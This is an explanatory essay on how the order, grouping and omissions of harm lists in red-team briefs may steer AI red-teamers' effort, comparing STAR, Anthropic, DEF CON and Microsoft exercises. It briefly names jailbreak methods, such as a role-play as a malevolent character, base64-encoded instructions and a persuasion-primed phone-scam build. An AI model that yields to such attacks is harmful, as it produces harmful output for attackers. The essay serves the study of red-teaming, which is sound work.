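# How the order and grouping of risk categories affect what AI red-teamers and evaluators test

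## What a red-team brief is and how its list of harms could steer testers

Red-teaming means looking for an AI system's failures by trying to make it produce harmful or unwanted output. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). The tester may be an employee of the developer, an outside specialist, a crowdworker paid by the task, or another AI model. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, splits an exercise into four stages: the organisers assemble a team and set objectives, the testers write attack prompts and enter them, someone works out which attacks drew harmful output, and the developer acts on the findings.

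A red-team brief is the written instructions that testers receive. Some briefs give little detail about what to look for. In 2022, for example, Anthropic's crowdworkers had the goal of making the AI "behave badly". Other briefs name several kinds of harm and define each one, for instance hate speech as language that attacks or demeans a group. (Both examples come from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026.) Each named kind of harm is a harm category, and a set of categories, often with headings and subheadings, is a taxonomy.

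Organisers often borrow the taxonomy. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at a security conference in October 2024 in which testers had to produce violations in six risk categories. The organisers had derived the six from a leading risk typology, and one of their aims was to find out how well a US government list worked as a framework for red-teaming. Testers can thus end up working from a shortened version of a list written for risk managers.

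Whoever writes such a list has to put the harms in some order and decide where one stops and the next begins. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether these choices change what testers test, by shuffling the harm categories in a human red-team brief and counting where the attempts went. In the closest work, from 2026, Feffer and colleagues varied how narrowly the instructions named a harm, but their testers were all AI models and they did not vary category order. Order is also missing from the thirteen dimensions they drew from a review of 228 exercises and methods. The case for an order effect in red-teaming therefore rests mostly on evidence from neighbouring fields, which may not carry over.

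This problem affects red-teaming much more than fixed benchmarks, the other common way of testing for harm. A benchmark gives every model the same predetermined prompts. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 of them, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. If a benchmark has a thousand prompts about privacy, every model gets all of them, wherever privacy appears in the documentation. Red-teamers decide what to test as they go. Ofcom counts this as a strength, since testers can "lean in" to a type of harm that looks like a weak spot, but it also notes that results from different exercises are hard to compare. This freedom also means that the layout of a page could influence where testers put their effort.

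### How published lists are ordered

Among the lists that testers are likely to meet, there is no shared convention about what first place means.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists twelve risks of generative AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), volume AI 600-1, usually known as the Generative AI Profile. The risks are in alphabetical order, from "CBRN Information or Capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) to "Value Chain and Component Integration". NIST does not give a reason for the order or tie it to priority. It suggests that organisations may want to allocate resources according to severity and likelihood, which they would have to judge for themselves.

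Alphabetical order is neutral in the sense that nobody chooses which risk comes first, but it makes each risk's place depend on its name. NIST's second entry is "Confabulation", meaning confidently stated falsehoods. NIST notes that people commonly call these "hallucinations", and under that name the risk would be fifth. The entry for weapons of mass destruction would be last if the list used that term.

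The Top 10 for LLM Applications, by contrast, ranks its entries, from LLM01 to LLM10. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, and covers security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. OWASP (2026) announced the current edition as having "updated rankings" and described it as a test of expert judgment against real incidents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, a vote among practitioners had a weight of three-quarters and a record of 7,714 incidents had a weight of one-quarter. Of those incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

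Practitioners' votes and the incident record sometimes ranked risks differently. Prompt injection, in which text fed to a model changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, is ranked first, but incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams defend hard against it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if voters overrated the risk. Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom, while the incident record had it near the top. It landed seventh, which Invicti thinks is probably still too low. A risk's place on this list mostly reflects how much experts worry about it, so a tester who works from the top down adopts their priorities, including any mistakes.

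The abstract of *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, names twelve hazards, starting with violent crimes and ending with specialised advice on elections, money, health and law. The list is not alphabetical, and the abstract does not rank the hazards. A summary by the AI Alliance sorts them into physical hazards, nonphysical hazards (psychological, social or economic damage) and contextual hazards, which depend on the situation. Each hazard has a short letter code, such as "hte" for hate and "prv" for privacy in the documentation of ai-blackteam, a third-party testing tool. Unlike OWASP's numbers, these codes do not suggest a ranking. Still, a reader who sees violent crimes at the top and financial advice at the bottom could understandably read the order as a scale of severity, whether or not anyone intended one.

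These lists also group harms differently. NIST puts hateful content in one entry with dangerous and violent content, while MLCommons has separate categories for hate, violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. The Allen Institute for AI catalogues many more variants in *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, including a Chinese safety assessment whose eight areas include separate ones for insult and for "unfairness and discrimination". A tester who had one afternoon and worked through every entry in turn would spend quite different amounts of time on hate speech, depending on which list the organiser had copied into the brief.

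### Four ways a list could steer effort

It helps to keep four routes apart, because they call for different remedies and leave different traces in a log of attempts.

The most obvious way a list of harms could steer testers is by influencing where they start. An order effect is a change in answers or behaviour caused only by the sequence in which items are shown. Primacy is an advantage for the items shown first, and recency is an advantage for those shown last. A tester with no particular view about ten categories may start with the top one. This would be satisficing, which means settling for an adequate answer to save effort instead of looking for the best one.

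Testing a category first doesn't necessarily mean testing it more, since a tester who begins with privacy may then work steadily through everything else. Order starts to matter when early results influence later choices, as they do when testers pursue an apparent weakness. A quick success in the first category may keep the tester there for the rest of the session, while a run of refusals may drive the tester away. Going first could therefore increase or reduce the number of attempts a category gets.

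The order of the list can also matter because testers run low on time and energy, which leaves less for the later categories. In a one-hour session, a tester who spends ten minutes on each category in NIST's list would finish the sixth, harmful bias, but never reach the ninth, information security. Testers with no deadline can still get tired, and may try only one careless prompt for each of the last few categories. This effect depends on testers working in order and on the session being too short, so a longer session should weaken it.

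When time is short, the effect of a category's position in the brief is hard to distinguish from the effect of its difficulty. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey of red-teaming practice found that crowdsourced teams under time pressure typically stuck to areas that were easy to attack, so harder areas might go completely untested. If a neglected category is also at the bottom of the brief, it is impossible to tell from a record of the exercise whether testers neglected it because of its position or its difficulty. Finding out would require running the exercise with the category in a different position.

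Headings are a third way a list could steer testers, and they have little to do with the order of its items. Partition dependence is the tendency of judgments or allocations to change when the same whole is divided into different categories. People dividing something up often lean towards equal shares for the categories they are shown. A footnote in NIST's document offers another way to group the same twelve risks: five under technical or model risks, six under misuse by humans, and three under ecosystem or societal risks. (These add up to fourteen because data privacy appears in all three groups.) If a tester divides effort evenly over the plain list, every risk gets 8.3%. If the tester instead divides it evenly over the three headings, and then evenly within each, data privacy gets 23.3%, environmental impacts 11.1%, and CBRN weapons 5.6%, although the risks themselves are the same. These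 figures are calculated, not observed, and no real tester is this mechanical.

Finally, a brief can steer testers by what it leaves out. A tester may never think of a missing harm, or may think of it and assume that it is out of scope. Every list omits something, sometimes on purpose. NIST, for example, limited its list to risks with an existing evidence base and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Kennedy and colleagues relay a related criticism of in-house red-teaming, that it favors the developer's own classification of harms over those that users might come up with. An open brief does not necessarily solve this, because testers working without a list also overlook harms and may keep to the easy areas, as the crowdworkers did.

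Shuffling the categories could reduce the effect of the list's order on where testers start and how they divide their time. No single harm would always come last, though each tester would still run out of time. Shuffling wouldn't change the headings or fill gaps in the list, so it would address perhaps half of the problem.

### Measuring coverage

Red-teamers use "coverage" to mean how much of the range of possible harms they tested, and how evenly. Kennedy and colleagues call a comprehensive view of this "harm surface" the primary objective of existing practice. The full range has no agreed boundary, so nobody can measure coverage of it outright, but testers can easily measure coverage of a given list. Three simple numbers describe much of that coverage.

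The first is each category's share: its attempts divided by all attempts. The second is the smallest of those shares, which shows whether anything was nearly or wholly ignored. The third is the effective number of categories. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, it is

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

With equal shares the formula gives the actual number of categories, and with every attempt in one category it gives 1. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species in a habitat. Here is how it behaves for 100 attempts over three categories:

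| Privacy | Hate speech | Self-harm | Smallest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 33 | 33 | 33% | 3.00 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 1.85 |
| 64 | 36 | 0 | 0% | 1.85 |

For the middle row, the squared shares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54. The effective number is 1 divided by 0.54, or about 1.85. The testers had three categories but spread their effort about as widely as if they had fewer than two. The bottom row has the same effective number, but nobody in that exercise tested self-harm, so the smallest share has to be reported alongside the effective number.

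None of these numbers depends on which harm testers focused on, so seventy attempts on privacy score the same as seventy on bioweapons. An organiser who fears one of them far more may want an uneven split. Attempts are also a crude unit, since one may be a single line and another an hour of conversation. If the log records time, the formula can use minutes instead. Coverage is separate from the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge scores as producing harmful output. A category with few recorded failures may be safe, or testers may barely have tried it. Feffer and colleagues make a similar point in their 2026 paper, that finding few harms in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

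The effective number depends on how the categories are drawn. Merging hate speech and self-harm in the middle row changes the shares to 70% and 30%, which gives an effective number of 1.72 out of a possible 2. That looks much more even than 1.85 out of 3, although the testers made the same attempts. A fair comparison of two briefs therefore has to sort the attempts from both exercises into one common set of categories, whichever list the testers saw.

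## Should testers be assigned harm categories or left to choose?

The order of a harm list can sway only testers who see the list and choose from it. An organiser can therefore avoid this effect either by assigning each tester a single harm or by providing no list and letting testers look wherever the system seems weak.

People who favour assigning harm categories worry mainly about uneven coverage, because they expect testers who choose for themselves to concentrate on the same few areas. Those who favour open briefs worry mainly about the range of harms covered, and object that a list contains only harms somebody has already thought of.

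In a 2024 survey of six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, Feffer and colleagues described the choice as a trade-off. Vague instructions avoid biasing testers towards the issues organisers prioritised, but testers with too little direction may report failures that matter little in real use. Developers in the survey often set broad goals in the hope of getting varied results, but did not always get them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists testers' instructions among the factors that can significantly change which risks an exercise covers.

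### How STAR assigns harms

*STAR* (2024), short for "SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming", makes the most developed case for assigning harm categories. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that open briefs, though meant to encourage broad exploration, tend to lead testers towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit. Rewards for easily identified harms make this worse. Buying more attempts is expensive and may not help, since many testers can go on exploiting the same weakness.

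They took the choice of harm away from the tester. Before each conversation, software filled in a template with randomly drawn values. The first was a rule from the company's content safety policy that the tester had to get the chatbot to break. The second was how adversarial to be: low, medium or high. The third was a use case, such as searching for information or looking for entertainment. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the software also drew a demographic group as the target from fifteen options: four racial groups, three genders, and eight combinations of a racial group with male or female.

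The tester still chooses the topic, and must commit to it before the conversation starts. In a sample brief from the paper, the rule forbids helping people get goods or services that could cause immediate physical harm. The tester must be "highly adversarial" while posing as someone who wants to understand a subject, and is allowed to beg, threaten and trick the chatbot. The tester then picks a topic on which the chatbot seems likely to break the rule, or asks for a random suggestion.

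In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations under these instructions. The conversations took 1,614 hours in total, or about twelve minutes each, and averaged sixteen turns. The organisers paid testers for the time they spent, so testers had no reason to rush.

Having software assign rules to testers at random removes most of the order problem. Testers never see the policy as a list, so a rule's place in it cannot influence where they start or what they skip when they get tired. How the policy is divided into rules can still matter. If the software draws every rule with equal probability, splitting one rule into two roughly doubles that harm's share of the effort, and testers will not notice. The people who write the policy and set up the draw therefore influence what gets tested, even though the page layout no longer does.

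The best evidence for STAR is that testers followed their assignments. Attacks were spread evenly over the demographic groups, except for three groups for which the organisers could not recruit enough participants. This even spread also made it possible to analyse combinations of race and gender. Neither race alone nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the chatbot produced hate speech or stereotypes, but a statistical model that included combinations of the two fitted the results significantly better (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). In exploratory tests, the chatbot was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. If testers had picked their own targets, some of these combinations might have had too few attacks to compare.

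Testers who were assigned a rule to break also found other failures. In conversations aimed at a demographic group, they got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% to 29% of cases, depending on whether they belonged to the group. They got it to break at least one rule in 35% to 41%. All of these failures were breaches of the company's own policy, so the results won't reassure someone who thinks the policy overlooks an important harm.

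### Did assignment widen coverage?

Weidinger and colleagues go further in their abstract, saying that their instructions lead to "improved coverage of the risk surface". To support this, they compared STAR with two exercises that had looser briefs. One was Anthropic's, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The other was a three-day public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where visitors attacked eight models. The researchers also included conversations that users of a chatbot had flagged as undesirable, to show failures in ordinary use.

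They took up to 4,000 random conversations from each dataset and converted each one into a list of numbers, so that conversations on similar subjects had similar numbers. They then flattened the result into a two-dimensional map and had an algorithm divide the map into twenty clusters, which reviewers labelled. The table shows the three largest clusters for each red-teaming exercise and the largest one for the flagged conversations, with the number of conversations from each dataset:

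| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Racism | 75 | 80 | 645 | 54 |
| Medical, wellness | 139 | 147 | 564 | 124 |
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Creative writing, sexually explicit | 613 | 74 | 65 | 152 |
| Crime, malicious use | 564 | 277 | 126 | 54 |
| Refusals, AI training | 128 | 682 | 35 | 347 |
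| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 122 | 494 | 7 | 24 |
| Account passwords and security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Advice, recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| All twenty clusters | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

The exercises clearly covered different topics. STAR's testers mostly produced conversations about bias and medicine, as their instructions intended. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured crime and sexual fiction, and the DEF CON contestants targeted passwords and personal data. Weidinger and colleagues point out that nobody had described these as key target areas for the two looser exercises, so an open brief also skews what gets tested, though not by design.

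That is good evidence of control, but not much evidence about breadth. Weidinger and colleagues are inconsistent about breadth. In the main text they say that the map shows STAR's coverage and "low clustering" compared with the others, but in the map's caption they describe "similar coverage and clustering". In their discussion they claim only that open instructions did not give broader coverage than structured ones.

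STAR is the most concentrated of the three when measured by the effective number of categories in the published counts. Out of a possible 20, it scores 7.4, compared with 8.3 for Anthropic and 10.3 for DEF CON. Some clusters, such as mathematics, are hardly harms, so a contestant who tries them raises the effective number without testing anything of interest. Removing the six clusters that best fit this description narrows the gap but keeps the order, with STAR at 6.9, Anthropic at 7.6 and DEF CON at 8.2 out of a possible 14.

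About half of STAR's sampled conversations fall into the three clusters on bias, racism and demographic hate, but this shouldn't count heavily against assignment. The coverage is lopsided partly because the organisers chose to concentrate on hate speech and stereotypes. With a different selection of topics, the same software could have spread testers over many more subjects. The claim should therefore be that STAR lets organisers decide what to cover, not that it covered more.

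Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the comparison. They used existing datasets and did not experimentally vary the method, and the exercises differed in nearly everything, not just the brief. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and a worker could finish at least two sets an hour, which means six minutes or less per conversation. Most of those conversations lasted one to four turns. Some workers saved effort by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a certain letter, for a certain group, and then changing the letter and the group. About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 people, so their habits could account for much of the clustering.

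The models also differed, and the style of a model's replies can affect where a conversation appears on the map. Anthropic's brief was not completely open, since it included a short list of example topics. These data are not enough to separate the effect of assigning harms on the clusters from the effects of pay, time, people and models. That would require randomly assigning testers to one brief or the other, with the same model and terms.

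Neither STAR's assigned brief nor the looser briefs behind the other two datasets led many testers to the topics users were complaining about. About 30% of the conversations that users flagged were in the cluster on advice and recommendations, which held about 1% of STAR's conversations and even smaller shares of the other two datasets. Another 13% were about software and image analysis, which the red-teamers rarely tested. The briefs don't account for all of this gap. STAR's testers could not upload files, for example, and users also flag replies that are useless but not harmful.

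### The case for open briefs

The argument for letting testers choose is based on AI systems' growing abilities. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, argues that a model with new abilities may cause harms that nobody fully understands yet. Safety benchmarks are of limited use for finding these harms because they measure "preexisting notions of harm". A red team can look for unfamiliar harms, define new categories for them and build tests, which may later become benchmarks.

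Their main example is persuasion. The team wondered what a scammer could do with a more persuasive model. They wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be harmed and gave it a set of persuasion techniques. They then connected the model to speech software so it could talk with a victim. A fixed set of text prompts would probably not have led them to build an automated phone scammer.

However, a tester assigned to look into fraud, but free to choose the means, could have built the same system. The example therefore supports letting testers choose their methods more than letting them choose the harm, and STAR's testers also had a good deal of freedom in their methods. Microsoft's argument is also about benchmarks, where the prompts are fixed. It applies to an assigned brief only to the extent that the harm categories are out of date.

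A second example fits the open view better. Members of the team talked with chatbots while playing users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one or intended to harm themselves. The team is now working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing such cases, with examples of acceptable and risky replies. The exploration is producing definitions that a later list could use, and someone has to do this work before there are sensible categories to assign.

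Random assignment can also waste effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may be unable to read instructions encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as plain letters and digits), so testing it with encoded attacks would probably be pointless. It may also know too little about chemical or biological weapons for that risk to need testing. A tester who understands the system will skip such tests, but testers assigned at random will keep getting them unless the organiser removes them first.

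Microsoft's team still chooses its tests methodically. Its first lesson is to start with the harm that could follow in the real world and work backwards to ways of causing it. For safety harms, it defines the categories with the company's responsible-AI office. The team members are professionals who set their own scope, so their experience may be a poor guide to what a crowdworker does with an open brief and half an hour.

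Weidinger and colleagues concede that specialised testers may find it harder to use their expertise under assigned parameters, and suggest giving experts the drawn values as inspiration instead of as requirements. They also kept to five parameters because people can hold only so many instructions in mind. They did not measure either effect, so STAR does not show how much skill is wasted when parameters are assigned.

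#### Inherited categories

Another argument for letting testers choose is that a list of categories may narrow their view of the problem. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of attack prompts. Twenty of them saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and several named coverage and diversity as measures of success. Yet those who reused existing data usually adopted its harm categories and judged diversity within them. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category in a published taxonomy. Interviewees rarely asked whether the taxonomies they used were complete.

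A long list of harms can even make a dataset's coverage look wider than it is. One interviewee said that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, contained more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of its sentences reworded the same action. Someone would have to read the prompts, not just count the labels, to notice that repetition.

One of the study's interviewees fixed 22 categories before testing started, while another collected people's real attempts to manipulate a chatbot and sorted them into six types afterwards. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think that the first method may miss unexpected harms, and that the second can catch them but depends more on the researcher's judgment. Researchers who choose categories afterwards still have to decide where to draw the boundaries, but those decisions can no longer influence the testers, which is an advantage if the concern is how a list affects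 behaviour.

These interviews offer at best suggestive evidence about testers who follow a brief. All 22 interviewees had a computing background, 15 were doctoral students, and they mostly built datasets. They described their own habits, and the study had no comparison group without inherited categories.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. One worked on a social media platform where an AI system writes comments under users' posts. The team had four members, each responsible for a different set of keywords, and they met to coordinate. The interviewee said their discussions stayed within the assigned keywords and had no broader goal. Defenders of assignment could fairly reply that a keyword list is a crude brief, and that STAR gave each tester a rule, a situation and a topic. But the case shows how testers can come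 to treat their assignment as the whole job, even when they meet regularly and could discuss what they might be missing.

Assessors of AI companies have started to ask for open-ended testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a separate score for finding unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming, and gives one developer 7% on it. Developers are expected to look for new kinds of risk and for changes within known kinds. For example, a model that can take in longer inputs may become dangerous in a familiar area where it used to be harmless. Even if a list names that area correctly, the tester might still need freedom to notice what has changed.

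#### Letting the public name harms

Another complaint is about who writes the list. Kennedy and colleagues favour large exercises open to the public, partly because in-house teams prefer the developer's categories. They add that popular taxonomies are often too general to fit the norms and values of a particular setting. STAR is open to the first criticism, since its rules come from the company whose model was tested.

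Their exercises did bring in new people. A pilot with NIST in autumn 2024 was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. But the organisers still decided what counted as a failure. Participants had to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The follow-up, the conference exercise with six set risk categories, drew its testers from the 30 highest scorers. A third exercise, with the government of Singapore, covered nine countries and languages, but its subject was bias.

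So the public had much more say in how to attack than in what to look for. The follow-up asked testers to judge how useful the risk categories were, which let them object afterward. Kennedy and colleagues do not report how many harms members of the public named that developers had missed, which is the figure most important to their argument.

### Open briefs have blind spots too

Anthropic's exercise suggests that testers without a list often fail to find the harms that lists leave out, which weakens the case for open briefs. Ganguli and colleagues did not define harm, and asked crowdworkers to be creative. None of the 324 workers tried to get harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on computer code. The organisers could have mentioned code in the instructions, but "erred on the side of being less prescriptive", and they say it is unclear how to strike the balance. Anthropic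 staff also found successful attacks that were missing from the crowdworkers' data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's harmlessness data, gives an idea of what red-teamers look for when nobody defines harm for them. It sorted their prompts into ten topics, including racist language, theft, pranks, drugs and violence. Most of the crowdworkers had taken harm to mean something racist, violent or illegal. Although their brief was open, they were in effect still working from a list, the sensible one most people would give if asked for examples of bad behaviour.

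One of the ten topics was "irrelevant", with prompts such as a question about whether time flows only forwards. Such prompts complicate a finding that otherwise favours letting testers choose. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label a sample of 1,000 attacks with a set of 20 tags, "Other" was a common choice. The researchers took this as some evidence that people discover attacks no taxonomy covers. They may be right, but reviewers could just as easily have chosen "Other" for harmless prompts. Someone would have to read those conversations and separate the harmless prompts from the new kinds of harm before the tag could count as evidence of discovery.

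Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a taxonomy with free search. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend scenarios built around particular communities, with harm categories that experts in the field help to define, instead of generic lists or unguided exploration. Hardly anyone in this literature argues for only assigned categories or only free choice. They disagree about how much of a tester's time should go to each, and later sections discuss designs that reserve some of that time for open search.

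### The factual questions behind the disagreement

The case for assigning harms depends heavily on why testers with open briefs cluster around the same ones. Weidinger and colleagues treat clustering as something people naturally do when they can choose, but the evidence fits equally well with short sessions and payment by the piece making easy targets attractive. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers in their case studies spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. They thought that combining a crowdsourced team with open instructions and generous resources might produce more variety, but none of the six exercises did so. The case for assigning harms would be much stronger if testers given a whole week still concentrated on crime and racism, and much weaker if clustering disappeared under those conditions, since organisers could then deal with it by paying for more time.

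Narrow instructions may also affect the quality of testers' attempts. The closest evidence comes from 2026 simulations by Feffer and colleagues, which used AI testers and no humans. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the brief named a broad area of harm, 16.1% when it named a subdivision, and 17.3% when it named one specific harm. These differences are small, and they measure success, so they don't show which brief led to a wider search. For people, the effect probably depends on skill. A novice may need to be told where to look, while randomly assigning a category to a specialist in medicine or fraud may waste more expertise than the more even coverage is worth. An exercise could test this by giving both assigned and open briefs to novices and specialists.

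The hardest things to establish are how many serious harms a good list misses and how often open testers find them. Supporters of assigned categories can accept that every list has gaps and still think open search is a poor way to fill them. An organiser could test this by counting the genuine, relevant failures from open sessions that fit no category on the list, then dividing by the hours spent. None of the exercises described here has published such a figure. If open testers found one new kind of harm in a thousand hours, most organisers would do better to assign categories and revise the list occasionally. At one every ten hours, keeping testers to the list would miss much of what they could find.

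## Should the list be ordered by severity or at random?

Listing the most severe harms first should let testers reach them before time runs out, while shuffling the list for each tester means that no harm gains or loses on average from its position. The argument for ordering by severity comes largely from safety engineering and the argument for shuffling from survey research, and neither was developed for red-team briefs.

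### Reaching the worst harms in time

Outside testers often have little time with a model before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what developers have disclosed about testing time. Google DeepMind gave testers a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. For comparison, miclchen quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks.

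The scope of testing can shrink too. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo planned to place six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's head of research then complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

The argument for ordering by severity is that if testers miss part of the list, it should be the part that matters least. Someone then has to decide which risks matter least, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this. The company starts with threat modelling, a structured way of identifying and prioritising risks, which takes into account early test results, past problems with its content policies, the context, and how people will probably use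 the system. OpenAI staff usually set the first priorities because they see the early results, and outside experts then refine or broaden them. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were closer to misinformation and bias.

OpenAI's instructions to testers may name the priority areas, but Ahmad and colleagues do not say that the instructions list harms by severity. Their appendix has an illustrative table of areas that an exercise might cover, which they do not present as a ranking. CBRN risks are eleventh in it, after privacy, law and election campaigns, although natural sciences, which overlaps with them, is first. An organiser who pasted the table into a brief would give testers an order that nobody had chosen to reflect severity.

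### What cockpit checklists do

For aviation checklists, *Cockpit Checklists*, by Degani and Wiener, recommends putting the most critical items as close as possible to the beginning. A captain usually calls for the taxi checklist at a quiet moment, when the plane is clear of obstacles and the crew knows where to go. The first item is therefore the most likely to be done properly, and an interruption becomes more likely with every minute. This rule can conflict with two of the paper's other guidelines, which are to follow the layout of the cockpit and to keep pace with outside workers such as fuelers. In most such cases, Degani and Wiener still recommend putting the critical items first.

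Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights, interviewed pilots from seven airlines and searched three databases of accidents and incidents. They did not test checklists in different orders, and they say the study was not meant to produce statistical estimates. The rule is therefore their considered judgment, based on seeing how crews get interrupted.

The reasoning about interruptions in cockpit checklists applies fairly well to a tester with a deadline, but other parts of the comparison are weaker. In the most common method, pilots set up the plane from memory, then use the list to catch mistakes. Each item is a quick check with a known right answer, whereas a red-teamer can spend days on one category without knowing whether it is finished. Red-teamers may also improve as they work, in which case the top category gets their least practised attempts.

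The model may also change during testing. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from an early version can be obsolete once the developer has updated it. If testers work in order of severity, they could test the worst harm on the version least like the one released to the public. Degani and Wiener address a similar problem with wing flaps, which a crew may have to reset if the runway changes. They recommend checking a very few critical items twice, but warn that crews may take the checks less seriously if too many are repeated. A red team could likewise test the worst harm first and then again on the final model.

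### Order as a source of error

Survey methodologists study how the design of a questionnaire affects the answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should use this work when they pay people to label data. An extremely hateful post, for example, may make the posts after it look milder. Annotators may also become more careful with practice, or more careless as they get bored. Eckman and colleagues suggest showing items in random order, so that no single order affects all annotators in the same way. They say this does not eliminate order effects.

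A red-team log is also data that people produce under instructions, so the same reasoning could apply. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a useful way to set it out. They treat each label as the truth plus three kinds of error:

label = true label + item difficulty + annotator's stable tendencies + situational noise.

Situational noise includes fatigue and distraction. If every tester works through the same list from top to bottom, fatigue always affects testing of the same categories, and its effect on the results looks like a property of those categories.

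Suppose a chatbot is equally weak on privacy, hate speech and self-harm, so a fresh tester would find ten failures in any of them. As testers tire, each misses two failures in the second category and four in the third. If everyone follows the order above, each tester finds ten failures for privacy, eight for hate speech and six for self-harm. Recruiting more testers only makes the false difference look more certain. If the organiser instead gives many testers separately shuffled lists, each category averages eight failures per tester. The comparison is then fair, although testers still miss as many failures overall. Shuffling the list for a single tester doesn't make the comparison fair, because that tester still gets tired in one particular order.

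A fixed order can therefore build its author's priorities into the findings. If someone worried about privacy lists it first, testers may find the most failures there, and the report will seem to confirm the worry. The skew may also carry over into later automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used red-teamers' prompts as seeds for automated evaluations and had GPT-4 generate more like them. If testers had written fewer prompts for the later categories, the automated tests could have under-covered those categories too.

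The best reply to this argument is that red-teaming isn't supposed to measure anything. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* describes its purpose as finding harms, and warns readers not to treat individual examples as a measure of how common a harm is. If everyone followed that warning, uneven counts would mislead nobody, and reaching the worst failures would matter far more than a fair comparison. But some exercises do make comparisons. STAR compared demographic groups, for example, and its results would have meant little if testers had always worked on one group while fresh and another while tired.

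Regulators may also push developers to treat their tests as measurements. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for evaluations of the most capable models to have "internal validity". Developers may demonstrate this by, for instance, controlling for confounding variables or repeating a test under different conditions. If a developer compares results across categories, the order in which testers worked through the categories is a plausible confounder. Reporting the order would at least let readers judge whether it affected the results. In slides on data labelling, Eckman (2024) says researchers should disclose, among other things, the order of observations.

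Random order also has a drawback. Eckman and colleagues point out that it is incompatible with active learning, in which an algorithm selects the most informative item to label next. Red-teamers do something similar by hand when they pursue a promising weakness, and a strictly random order would interrupt them.

### A worked example of testing that stops early

Suppose three harm categories each need ten hours of testing, and testers work on one at a time. Testing is equally likely to stop after 10, 20 or 30 hours. The organiser gives the categories severity weights of 6, 3 and 1, and testers earn a category's weight in points when they finish it.

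| Order | Points at 10 hours | At 20 hours | At 30 hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By severity, ranking correct | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8.33 |
| Random | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10 | 6.67 |
| By severity, ranking backwards | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5.00 |

In random order, each category is equally likely to be first, second or third, so it has a two-thirds chance of getting its ten hours. The expected total is two-thirds of 10 points, or 6.67. The bottom row gives the result if the true weights are 1, 3 and 6, so that testers begin with the harm that matters least.

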